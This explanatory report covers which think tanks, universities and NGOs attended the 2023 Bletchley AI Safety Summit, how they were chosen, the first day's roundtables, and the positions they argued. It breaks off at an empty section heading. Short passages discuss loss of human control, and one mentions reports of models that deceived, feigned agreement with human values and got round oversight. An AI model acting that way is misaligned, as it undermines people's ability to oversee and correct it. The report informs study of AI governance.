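# Think tanks, universities and NGOs invited to the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

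## Which research and civil society bodies were on the guest list, and how were they chosen?

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. It invited ministers, technology companies, researchers and campaigners. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the meeting in June. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), a Washington Post article republished by ITPro Today, recalled that policymakers at that point were "in a state of panic". Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and ChatGPT had been out for about six months. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two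 representatives for the summit, explained the timing to MPs a week after it ended, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, and that neither the government nor the developers could tell in advance what such models would be able to do.

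That worry limited the summit's agenda to "frontier AI", the government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a set of guidance pages about the event, gives priority to misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and to the loss of human control over advanced systems. Officials accepted that bias, misinformation and mass automation were risks too, but thought that existing international bodies and national governments could handle them better. According to ITPro Today, Joe White, the UK's technology envoy to the United States, told the Washington Post that Sunak did not want to duplicate the work of the G7.

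On the first day, the guests split into eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks, including one on elections, bias, crime and inequality, and four with what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. For the second day, the programme page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed a meeting of "a small group of governments, companies and experts" chaired by Sunak, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met her foreign counterparts.

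Twenty-eight governments, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI and on cooperation to address them. Clifford told MPs that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists an agreement between governments and leading companies to test frontier models before and after release, and a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

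### The 46 names

The government published its guest list on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The attendee page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 entries: 27 foreign governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 40 entries for industry, and 46 under "Academia and civil society". It names no individuals. The page lists the 46 varied bodies alphabetically; the table groups them by type and keeps the government's spellings.

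| Kind of body | Number | Names on the list |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | 6 | Alignment Research Center; Centre for AI Safety; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Centre for the Governance of AI; Concordia AI; Future of Life Institute |
| Digital rights, accountability and public-interest technology groups | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute; AI Now Institute; Algorithmic Justice League; Centre for Democracy and Technology; Collective Intelligence Project; Mozilla Foundation; Partnership on AI |
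| General think tanks | 3 | Brookings Institution; Carnegie Endowment; RAND Corporation |
| Universities and their centres | 17 | Berkman Center (Harvard); Blavatnik School of Government; Columbia; ETH AI Center; Liverpool John Moores; National University of Cordoba; National University of Singapore; Oxford Internet Institute; Stanford Cyber Policy Institute; Stanford; Université de Montréal; University College Cork; Birmingham; California, Berkeley; Oxford; Southern California; Virginia |
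| Research institutes and programmes | 5 | Alan Turing Institute; Cohere for AI; Institute for Advanced Study; Mila; Responsible AI UK |
| National academies | 3 | British Academy; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Royal Society |
| Funders | 1 | Open Philanthropy |
| State and intergovernmental bodies | 3 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; African Commission on Human and People's Rights; Technology Innovation Institute |
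| Unclear | 1 | Real ML |

The AI safety organisations are all concerned with catastrophic outcomes, but they do different work. The Alignment Research Center, in California, had tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own. The Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The two British groups work on policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI does research, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises government on extreme risks. Concordia AI, in Beijing, promotes AI safety in China and exchange with researchers abroad.

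Most of the digital rights and accountability groups start from harms that people already suffer. AI Now, in New York, studies the power of large technology companies. The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against bias in automated systems and became known for its work on facial recognition. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in Washington, defends civil liberties online. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in London, researches how data and AI affect society, and the Collective Intelligence Project tests ways for the public to take part in decisions about the technology. Partnership on AI fits this group least well because large technology firms founded it, and its members still include firms as well as charities and universities.

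The list has separate entries for the University of Oxford and two of its departments, the Blavatnik School and the Oxford Internet Institute, and two entries for Stanford. Counting each university once leaves 43 institutions. Many of the university entries probably stand for one scholar whom the government wanted to attend, since a university as such has no position on frontier AI. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) supports this interpretation. It reports about 150 representatives, little more than one for each of the 120 entries, even before allowing for ministers who brought colleagues.

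By this report's count, 22 of the 46 bodies had their headquarters in the United States and 13 in Britain, together about three quarters of the list. The American figure includes Real ML, an uncertain case, and would be 21 without it. Canada had three bodies, China two, and Argentina, the Gambia, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates one each. The American share was similar among industry attendees, where 20 of the 40 entries had their headquarters in the United States, according to *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an analysis by the British technology news site UKTN.

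Several regions had only one body, or none, in this part of the list. Latin America had the National University of Cordoba. Africa had the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is an organ of the African Union, so there were no African universities or charities. South Asia had no entry, though India's government attended. University College Cork was the only body from the European Union, which was then finishing a major AI law.

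The official categories are loose, so the figure of 46 includes organisations that don't fit them neatly. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British state agency that funds high-risk research. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and had released the Falcon large language models earlier in 2023, so it was a developer as much as a research centre. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company listed separately under industry. Open Philanthropy funds other organisations, including several of the AI safety groups on the list.

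Some of the 40 industry entries also fit their category poorly. They include Apollo Research, a small London group that tests models for deceptive behaviour; EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open models; and the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic and investment network of eBay's founder. The government called the category "industry and related organisations", which leaves room for such entries, and UKTN counted 34 technology companies and six entries of other sorts in it. If "civil society" has its usual meaning of charities, campaign groups and think tanks, the first three rows of the table come closest to it, with 16 of the 120 names.

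### How the government chose them

No published document sets out criteria for the invitations. The UK government came closest in its introduction to the summit, where it promised to gather a limited group from government, business, universities and civil society "who have already done thinking in this area". It also limited attendance to around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. The requirement for prior thinking is vague, and it favours organisations that had written about frontier AI before the summer of 2023, which few outside the English-speaking world and China had done.

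Clifford wrote on X that he expected about 100 people, divided roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and representatives of international civil society, according to Tech Monitor. He also wrote of "very tough decisions about invitations" and gave the small venue as one reason, as reported in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that the size of Bletchley Park was a drawback, but that it made the department more disciplined about whom to invite and what to discuss.

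Taken literally, four equal parts would have given academics and civil society half the seats, but they make up 38 per cent of the entries on the published list. The comparison is rough because Clifford was counting people while the list is of organisations, and because final attendance was 50 per cent higher than planned. Still, it suggests that the extra places did not go mainly to universities and charities.

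Emran Mian, the senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology who gave evidence beside Clifford, came closest to explaining the selection afterwards. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that choosing the guests meant judging which countries, civil society organisations, academics, universities and companies "should be part of this conversation". This doesn't explain what those judgements were based on. When Dawn Butler, a Labour member, told him that some organisations felt left out, he replied that the press had exaggerated the split between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk, and that the guest list did not favour either. On the names alone he has a point, since the list had seven rights and accountability groups and six AI safety organisations. That balance does not settle whether the complaints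 of those left out have merit.

Being close to the organisers probably helped. Before the summit, the department ran official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and all four are on the guest list (techUK under industry). Clifford chaired ARIA, and Jonathan Black, Sunak's other representative, was on leave from the civil service as a fellow of the Blavatnik School. Both institutions are also on the list, but that doesn't prove favour. The entries may only reflect the organisers' own affiliations, and there is no way to tell without individuals' names.

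According to one anonymous source in the Washington Post article carried by ITPro Today, the office of Kamala Harris, the American vice president, "played a role in ensuring civil society leaders were invited" when there was concern that the list would lean towards industry. The reporters did not specify which invitations her office had secured, but they named three people they expected to attend, including the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology. The guest list is consistent with this account, since six of the seven rights and accountability groups are American, compared with three of the six AI safety organisations. But British officials could have produced the same list by picking the best-known groups, and a single anonymous source is weak evidence for any claim stronger than that her office helped.

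The engagement page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that hundreds of people and organisations took part in 24 events before the summit, and presents these events as a way to hear from those who could not have a seat.

### What the list leaves open

The department released the names only about a day before the sessions began, so outsiders had little time to examine its choices. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* reports that journalists who asked about two weeks ahead were told "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance", which officials called entirely normal. By 23 October the invitations had gone out, and UKTN was piecing together a guest list from press reports and from companies that confirmed they had been invited.

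The government then published a list of organisations that had said they would come. It does not show whom the government invited, who declined, or who confirmed and stayed away. It also does not separate the two days, although Clifford told MPs that the second had "a separate invite list". This matters particularly for the 46 bodies, because Sunak met the companies and a chosen group of governments on the second day. The UK government's summary mentions civil society representatives at those talks but does not name them.

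On 22 November 2023, an MP asked the department to publish both the invitation list and the attendance list. Saqib Bhatti, a minister there, replied six days later with a link to the list already online, which he described as the organisations that had attended. He did not mention the invitations. Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary records, has the exchange in *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In January 2024, an MP identified by StreetGuide (2024) as Labour's Andrew Western made a narrower request, for the names of the people who had represented each organisation and government. This time Bhatti described the list more precisely, as those who had confirmed before the summit. He promised a more detailed list "in due course" and attributed the delay to the need to comply with the GDPR, the law on personal data (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

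There is no sign that the fuller list was ever published. Sunak's government lost office in July 2024. In January 2026, the last entry in the update history of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) was still the addition of the original list on 31 October 2023. In May 2026, the main page for the event, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, still linked only to that list of governments and organisations. Evidence that a particular person attended for one of the 46 has to come from the organisations' own announcements, press reports, or the few official documents that name a roundtable's chair.

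## Who represented these bodies, and what part did they play in the sessions?

Evidence of that kind places a named person from ten of the 46 bodies at Bletchley Park. It is strongest for session chairs, because the UK government published their names and employers with its notes on the first day's discussions. Some guests also wrote about attending. In Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, Rebecca Finlay, who heads the organisation, described chairing a roundtable. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave his impressions of the first day in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Helen Margetts (2023) did the same for the Oxford Internet Institute in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*.

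Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, gave a speech on the second day, which AI Now published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) with a note that she took part on both days. Brian Tse is named in *AI Safety in China #4*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, which he runs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) introduces the signatories of a joint statement as attendees of the summit. They include Alondra Nelson and Camille François, according to the copy in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*.

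| Body | Representative | Day | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Amba Kak | Both | Speech published by AI Now, Kak |
| Blavatnik School of Government | Ciaran Martin | First | Own essay, Blavatnik School of Government |
| Carnegie Endowment | Tino Cuéllar | First | Roundtable chair, UK government |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yi Zeng | First | Roundtable chair, UK government |
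| Columbia University | Camille François | First | Signed the communique as a participant, AI Now Institute |
| Concordia AI | Brian Tse | Not stated | Newsletter, Concordia AI |
| Institute for Advanced Study | Alondra Nelson | First | Signed the communique as a participant, AI Now Institute |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Helen Margetts | First | Own essay, Margetts |
| Partnership on AI | Rebecca Finlay | First | Roundtable chair, UK government; own essay, Partnership on AI |
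| Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Marietje Schaake | First | Roundtable chair, UK government |

Margetts also directed a programme at the Alan Turing Institute, which had its own entry on the guest list, and she may have represented both institutions.

The table omits a few likely guests. The Washington Post expected Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), to attend, and CDT published the *Civil Society Communique* (2023), but neither fact shows that Givens did attend. Chinasa Okolo of Brookings and Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Mozilla plausibly attended, but this is unconfirmed. Yoshua Bengio very probably attended, since Mila and the Université de Montréal, where he worked, both had entries. The UK government's summary of the summit announces his commission to lead a scientific report without confirming that he was there.

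There is evidence that other bodies sent representatives, but it does not name them. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League signed the communique as participants. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote in its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) that it had "offered remarks at the summit itself". It had also written memos for British policymakers and lent staff to the department that organised the summit, which probably gave it more influence than speaking did. No representative can be identified for the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Future of Life Institute, RAND or Responsible AI UK, but that is no reason to think that they stayed away.

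The gap is larger for some groups than for others, though. Only one of the six AI safety organisations, Concordia AI, has a confirmed representative, while six of the ten people in the table came from universities or from the rights and accountability groups. Critics of the agenda had a reason to publish their names that week, so they probably made up a smaller share of the people in the room than of the names on record.

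Some of the bodies have since changed their names or structure. The Alignment Research Center's testing team became a separate organisation called METR. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and Cohere for AI became Cohere Labs. GovAI planned to become independent during 2024, leaving Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it.

### The first day's roundtables

The eight roundtables ran in two sets of four, starting with those on risks. Margetts put each at 35 delegates. Four tables of that size would have seated nearly all of the summit's 150 or so participants at once, so most guests probably attended one session in each set.

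Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review* reported that the press had no access. The chairs gave short accounts on a livestream at the end of the day. The official notes attribute no remark to any participant. Officials went over the points with the chairs and published them the same day. Finlay wrote that she set out six takeaways from her session, and the published version has six points, so the chairs seem to have had real influence on the text. Because the notes were agreed, they probably understate how much people disagreed.

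Ministers or officials chaired four of the eight sessions. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the session on misuse, and Josephine Teo of Singapore chaired the one on loss of control. Michelle Donelan chaired the session on AI developers, and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, chaired the one on scientists. The other four chairs came from the 46 bodies.

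Yi Zeng, who studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the discussion of unpredictable advances. His group expected more surprises as investment grew. One reason it gave was that models can connect to other systems in so many combinations that the results are hard to foresee before release. It wanted developers to test new models rigorously in secure conditions, and not to rush the tests for the sake of the models' benefits. The group also worried that nobody can withdraw open models after release if they turn out to be dangerous, though it acknowledged their value for transparency and research. At the opening plenary that morning, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had defended the open release of models, according to an analyst quoted in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023).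 The notes don't record Zeng's own view, but the session evidently did not follow Beijing's position even though its chair was Chinese.

The session on risks to society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, reached the bluntest conclusions. The group concluded that known frontier AI poses "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It asked governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to use public procurement to put good evaluation into practice. It also wanted tests to cover effects on society and continue after a system is in use, and citizens, including young people, to sit on government advisory boards.

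In Teo's session on loss of control, "existential" meant something quite different. Participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk, because they needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. By 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) could cite developers' reports of models that deceived, feigned agreement with human values and got round oversight. Participants in the session were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human control, but saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. Despite this uncertainty, they considered the more drastic policy of tighter restrictions on some frontier development, and potentially even a pause, if governments could stop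 bad actors from getting around it.

One group was concerned with the survival of democratic institutions and the other with the survival of humanity. Both could be right, but they competed for the same attention, and the wording that officials chose afterwards favoured the second. In the UK government's overall summary, participants recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". Those were the subjects of the three risk sessions other than Schaake's. Her session had found an existential threat, but the overall summary mentions only "suggestions" that wider societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat" to democracy, human rights and equality.

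In the second set of roundtables, Finlay chaired the discussion of what national policymakers should do. Her group rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites, and gave product safety laws and sandboxes (schemes that let firms test products under a regulator's supervision) as examples of rules that can help innovation. It wanted governments to deal with existing and emerging risks together, share resources and standards, and work out what the new AI safety institutes would do. In her account for Partnership on AI, Finlay described a clear recognition that policymakers should not have to choose between current and future harms. This position is close to the compromise the government wanted from the summit.

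Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, chaired the session on the international community. Participants set three priorities for the next twelve months: a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and the risks it poses, a coordinated approach to safety research and model evaluations, and partnerships to spread the benefits and reduce global inequalities. On the livestream, Cuéllar warned against AI becoming "a province in the Global North", according to Computer Weekly.

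In its notes, the group was vaguer about who should do all this, leaving the work to "a range of multilateral fora" whose efforts should complement one another. Margetts recalled sharper disagreement at the summit, where people made separate cases for at least eight international organisations to take the lead, including the UN, UNESCO and the OECD. She wrote that real cooperation would mean choosing between them.

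The best evidence of what civil society guests did in the sessions comes from Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister. She told Computer Weekly that companies had presented their safety policies, which sounded nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". People from NGOs, research institutes and governments had replied that this was not good enough. Van Huffelen came away convinced that governments needed to regulate as fast as they could. Donelan's session on developers reached a similar but milder conclusion, that company policies were only a baseline, needed to improve within months, and did not replace regulation. McLean's group of scientists wanted AI developers to bear the burden of proving it safe, with researchers designing the tests.

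Martin saw three camps in the discussions. The first feared that AI could cause human extinction. The second, strongly represented by Meta, was optimistic about the technology and thought its dangers relatively mild. He put himself in the third, the "securo-pragmatists", who see AI as a series of separate and manageable problems. In the essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, he judged that the fear of extinction "dominated some of the Bletchley discussions, but by no means all". The contrast between Teo's and Schaake's sessions supports his judgement.

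### The second day

No one from the 46 bodies chaired a session on 2 November. The UK government's notes for that day cover three roundtables, all chaired by British ministers. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, chaired one on priorities up to 2028. Donelan chaired another on next steps after the summit, and co-chaired one with James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, on the opportunities AI offers.

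Dowden's group endorsed an approach that would bring in academia and civil society. Donelan's group discussed deepfakes and disinformation in elections, which had also been part of Schaake's remit the day before. The notes on Donelan's group call for a coordinated effort "between governments and industry" but do not mention the citizens and civil society groups that participants in Schaake's session had wanted to involve.

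Officials published no count of the civil society guests who stayed for the second day. Of the ten people in the table, only Kak is certain to have attended it, while Martin and Margetts both wrote of attending the first. Together with the separate invitation list and the small size of the group Sunak gathered, this suggests that few stayed. Kak warned government leaders and AI executives there about the concentration of power in a handful of companies.

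According to the UK government, the civil society representatives who stayed met leaders and developers that day and joined them in affirming the need for deeper cooperation. The main agreement, a plan for testing new models, was between countries and companies only. Governments undertook to develop public testing and safety research, as their circumstances allowed, and companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Neither set of commitments gave outside researchers or charities a defined role.

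### Bengio's report

On the second day, the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain's technology department commissioned Bengio to chair the group writing it. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Body. Other leading academics would write the report with him, advised by an expert panel from the participating countries. The report was meant to give governments a common account of the evidence before they debated policy.

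Brent Mittelstadt, the Oxford Internet Institute's director of research, told the University of Oxford (2023) that researchers had studied AI ethics, regulation and safety intensively for a decade and had already developed many technical and policy solutions. To him, a general agreement that more research was needed felt like a step in the wrong direction. His objection is stronger for the harms of systems already in use than for the behaviour of models that nobody had yet built.

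The project continued after the government that commissioned it left office. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full version, the *International AI Safety Report*, appeared in January 2025. It began as a single commission but is now a recurring publication, with a second edition, also chaired by Bengio, released in February 2026.

Singer and colleagues note that Zeng served on the expert advisory panel for the 2025 report and that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. For at least these two of the institutions invited to Bletchley, the summit led to work that continued long after the two-day event.

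### Who came from China

Sunak's decision to invite China was contentious at home, and his predecessor Liz Truss criticised it publicly. According to Henshall, Sunak replied that no serious AI strategy could leave out the leading AI powers. Wu led the government delegation. Concordia AI says the non-governmental attendees "included" representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as Tse. They came from the same four Chinese organisations that appear on the guest list, two under civil society and two under industry. This match is good evidence that the group was small, although "included" means there may have been others. "Non-governmental" is a loose description of the Academy, which is a state institution, and of Zeng, who sits on a national committee that helps shape China's AI governance policies.

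The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, appears in neither source. Nothing shows that Britain invited it, but the government never published its invitations, so outsiders cannot rule out that BAAI was invited and declined. Zeng had earlier directed BAAI's research centre on AI ethics and safety, but he chaired his session at Bletchley as a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so his presence does not mean that BAAI attended.

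There is no evidence that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, attended either, and Tsinghua is not on the guest list. There may be some confusion because he was prominent in events around the summit. He, Bengio and others convened a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park, another English country house, which produced a joint statement on AI risk shortly before the summit. He also co-wrote a paper calling for tighter regulation, published on 26 October. Neither the meeting nor the paper was part of the official programme.

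For a 2025 Carnegie Endowment publication, Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media and Communist Party documents. They found that including senior Chinese experts in international forums and statements had "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority" in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. Their two main examples were Bletchley and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which Zeng had signed. They also argued that the new British and American safety institutes, announced around the time of the summit, encouraged a group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek a counterpart. That effort led to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025 with BAAI and Tsinghua among its members.

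The finding is plausible, but it doesn't isolate the summit's effect. Chinese scientists had been discussing catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and Beijing had announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley. Carnegie also attended the summit, and its president chaired a session, so it is not entirely impartial. Its researchers are nonetheless cautious about the result. They found few signs that the new association would test Chinese models itself, as the British institute does with models from companies in Britain, and they suspect that the government backs it mainly to have a voice abroad.

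## What did the invited bodies argue?

The guests' own publications are the best record of what they wanted. Twelve of them issued a joint communique on 1 November, during the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT both host the text, with the same signatories. Seven are organisations: those two, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Real ML and Responsible AI UK. The other five signed as individuals: Alondra Nelson, Camille François, Marietje Schaake, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, and Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Mozilla.

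Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* counted 11 organisations, which matches neither figure. The signatories wrote in their statement that frontier models may have motivated the summit, but that existing systems were already harming people. The magazine made this sound harsher, reporting that they had accused the summit of doing the world a disservice by dwelling on future risks.

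### The case for present harms

The communique begins with software that affects workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric checks in migration and education. Its signatories saw a decade of evidence that such systems cause harm, including discrimination, privacy lapses and damage to competition. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then add new ones that would require independent testing at every stage of development and use, establish legal liability and redress when something goes wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions. They argued against waiting, partly on the grounds that a society without the laws and institutions to deal with current AI will not be ready for future AI.

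They also called for any research institute that the summit might produce to study AI where people use it, as well as in laboratories, and to ask whether a task needs AI at all. They argued that research meant to inform policy should be independent of industry, and that regulators and researchers should set the terms of access to companies' data. They said governments should not wait for further studies before requiring transparency and testing, because the evidence already justified both.

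The signatories rejected self-regulation and pointed to the life sciences, cars and aerospace, where they argued that safety rules had enabled innovation. The comparison works well for a hiring tool or a diagnostic system, which has a defined use to test against, but less well for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

Two months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had set out a fuller objection to the summit's scope in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023). Davies and Birtwistle divided AI harms into accidents, misuse, supply-chain harms such as poor labour practices, and structural harms such as concentrated economic power. They warned that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international governance. They also thought "frontier" AI was a poor target for regulation because there was no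 agreed test for it and the frontier keeps moving. Some people in industry were already claiming that no model then in use qualified as frontier AI. The institute's research suggested that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, so a system far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's chief executive, told Scientific American that the summit's narrow focus "might distract from the urgent need" to deal with AI's existing effects on people's rights. CDT's research had found that generative AI puts people who don't speak English at a disadvantage, because most of the training data are in English. Okolo, who, according to the magazine, attended the summit, objected that the main conversations left out harms to data labellers, who tag the material models learn from. She considered them arguably the most essential workers in AI development.

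Amba Kak's speech on the second day was about economic power. She argued that a handful of companies had accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital while regulators delayed. She said larger models, which people at the summit talked about as if they were inevitable, need more of what few firms control: Nvidia's chips, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and proprietary datasets. She thought this concentration was bad for innovation, national security and democracy, and exposed the financial system to single points of failure. The harm she described is both a present and a future risk, because it already exists and grows as frontier AI advances.

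Kak also responded to the plan for testing models before release, which Sunak had just announced. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. She welcomed independent testing but said the agreement would be fragile until lawmakers made it binding. She questioned why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits, and doubted that evaluators would have the money, access and legal protection they needed to be independent. She also objected that a plan for testing new models did not address those already on the market.

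The testing agreement also covered fewer countries than some of its admirers thought. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), which called the summit a major diplomatic achievement, wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had joined the agreement, but none of the four is on the government's list. Carnegie had probably confused the agreement with the Bletchley Declaration.

### The case for catastrophic risk

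Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for the opposite priority in speeches and interviews before the summit. Berkeley was on the guest list, but that doesn't show that Russell attended. In the essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin summarised Russell as arguing that people have, for the first time, deliberately set out to create something cleverer than themselves and look likely to succeed.

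In July, Russell (2023) had told a US Senate committee why he thought that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed human abilities in every area, could be fatal. He said that nobody knew how to control AGI or how to be certain that it would stay safe. But its potential benefits were attracting huge investment, which he expected to increase as AGI came closer, so development would continue whether or not anyone had learned to control it. Russell proposed basic safety requirements and wanted systems that violated them to be removed from the market. He wanted the same rules to address present harms.

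Critics disputed the premise that such systems were coming. Martin cites Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that energy and water supplies limit this sort of risk. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, cited a survey of 738 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of AI surpassing humans in every domain before 2060. The survey is weak evidence for any particular date, but Russell's argument requires only that developers have a real chance of success and that safety research takes longer than building the systems.

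The AI safety organisations on the guest list mostly shared his concern, and they brought different proposals.

The Future of Life Institute made the most detailed proposals. Brakel (2023), in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, called for independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, and for a ban on deploying any system that failed. He also proposed that governments license large training runs and that a working group design a global agency for advanced AI. He suggested opening the summit with harms that had already happened, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which government systems wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people.

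The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, published on the summit's opening day, calls the voluntary agreements on offer "no substitute for binding legal requirements". It also lists the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, among the participants. The center's undated one-page brief, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, supports a proposal from AI Now to make the original developers of general-purpose models legally liable. According to the brief, liability would stop developers from using a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to businesses that build on their models. It would also help people already harmed by AI and give developers a reason to consider safety before release.

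The Alignment Research Center's testing team, ARC Evals (now METR), proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies" without waiting for a law. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities its current safeguards can handle, tests its models for such capabilities, and pauses if they appear before adequate safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer could not deploy it, even internally, without reliable ways to stop such use. If the developer could not protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, it would also have to stop developing further models with that capability.

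Anthropic had already adopted such a policy and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The obvious weakness is that the company sets the limits, runs the tests and decides when to stop. ARC Evals asked for outside critique and ways to verify compliance, but a company could decline both. On 26 October, after readers worried that ARC Evals was offering the policies as a replacement for regulation, it revised its text to say that it was not.

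In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center guessed that very good policies of this kind could cut the risk from AI tenfold and still leave a lot of it. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause would be safer, though politically difficult. One reader replied that such policies would create a perception of safety without the substance and help companies avoid accountability.

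GovAI took no collective position but published proposals on its website under its researchers' names. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a pilot scheme in which leading AI companies would share information with the government's Office for AI, so that officials could anticipate new capabilities and risks. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim drew on an expert workshop to argue for inviting China. They reasoned that the OECD and the G7 would leave China out, and that it would be more likely to accept rules it had helped to write. One workshop participant objected that China's presence could make the meeting less productive.

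The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted governments to require AI companies to report on their work. In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, it argued that governments could start introducing this requirement immediately while they worked out the rest of regulation. It also feared that the summit would centre on company chiefs and national leaders. It wanted civil society closely involved as a counterweight to industry, including in the preparations, when it expected much of the substance to be settled.

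RAND contributed research. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, RAND researchers were studying whether language models help someone plan a biological weapon more than an ordinary internet search would. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what is easy to find adds little danger. RAND also published a report on protecting model weights from theft, which the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted the week after the summit. ARC Evals' scheme depends on that kind of security.

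### The Ditchley statement

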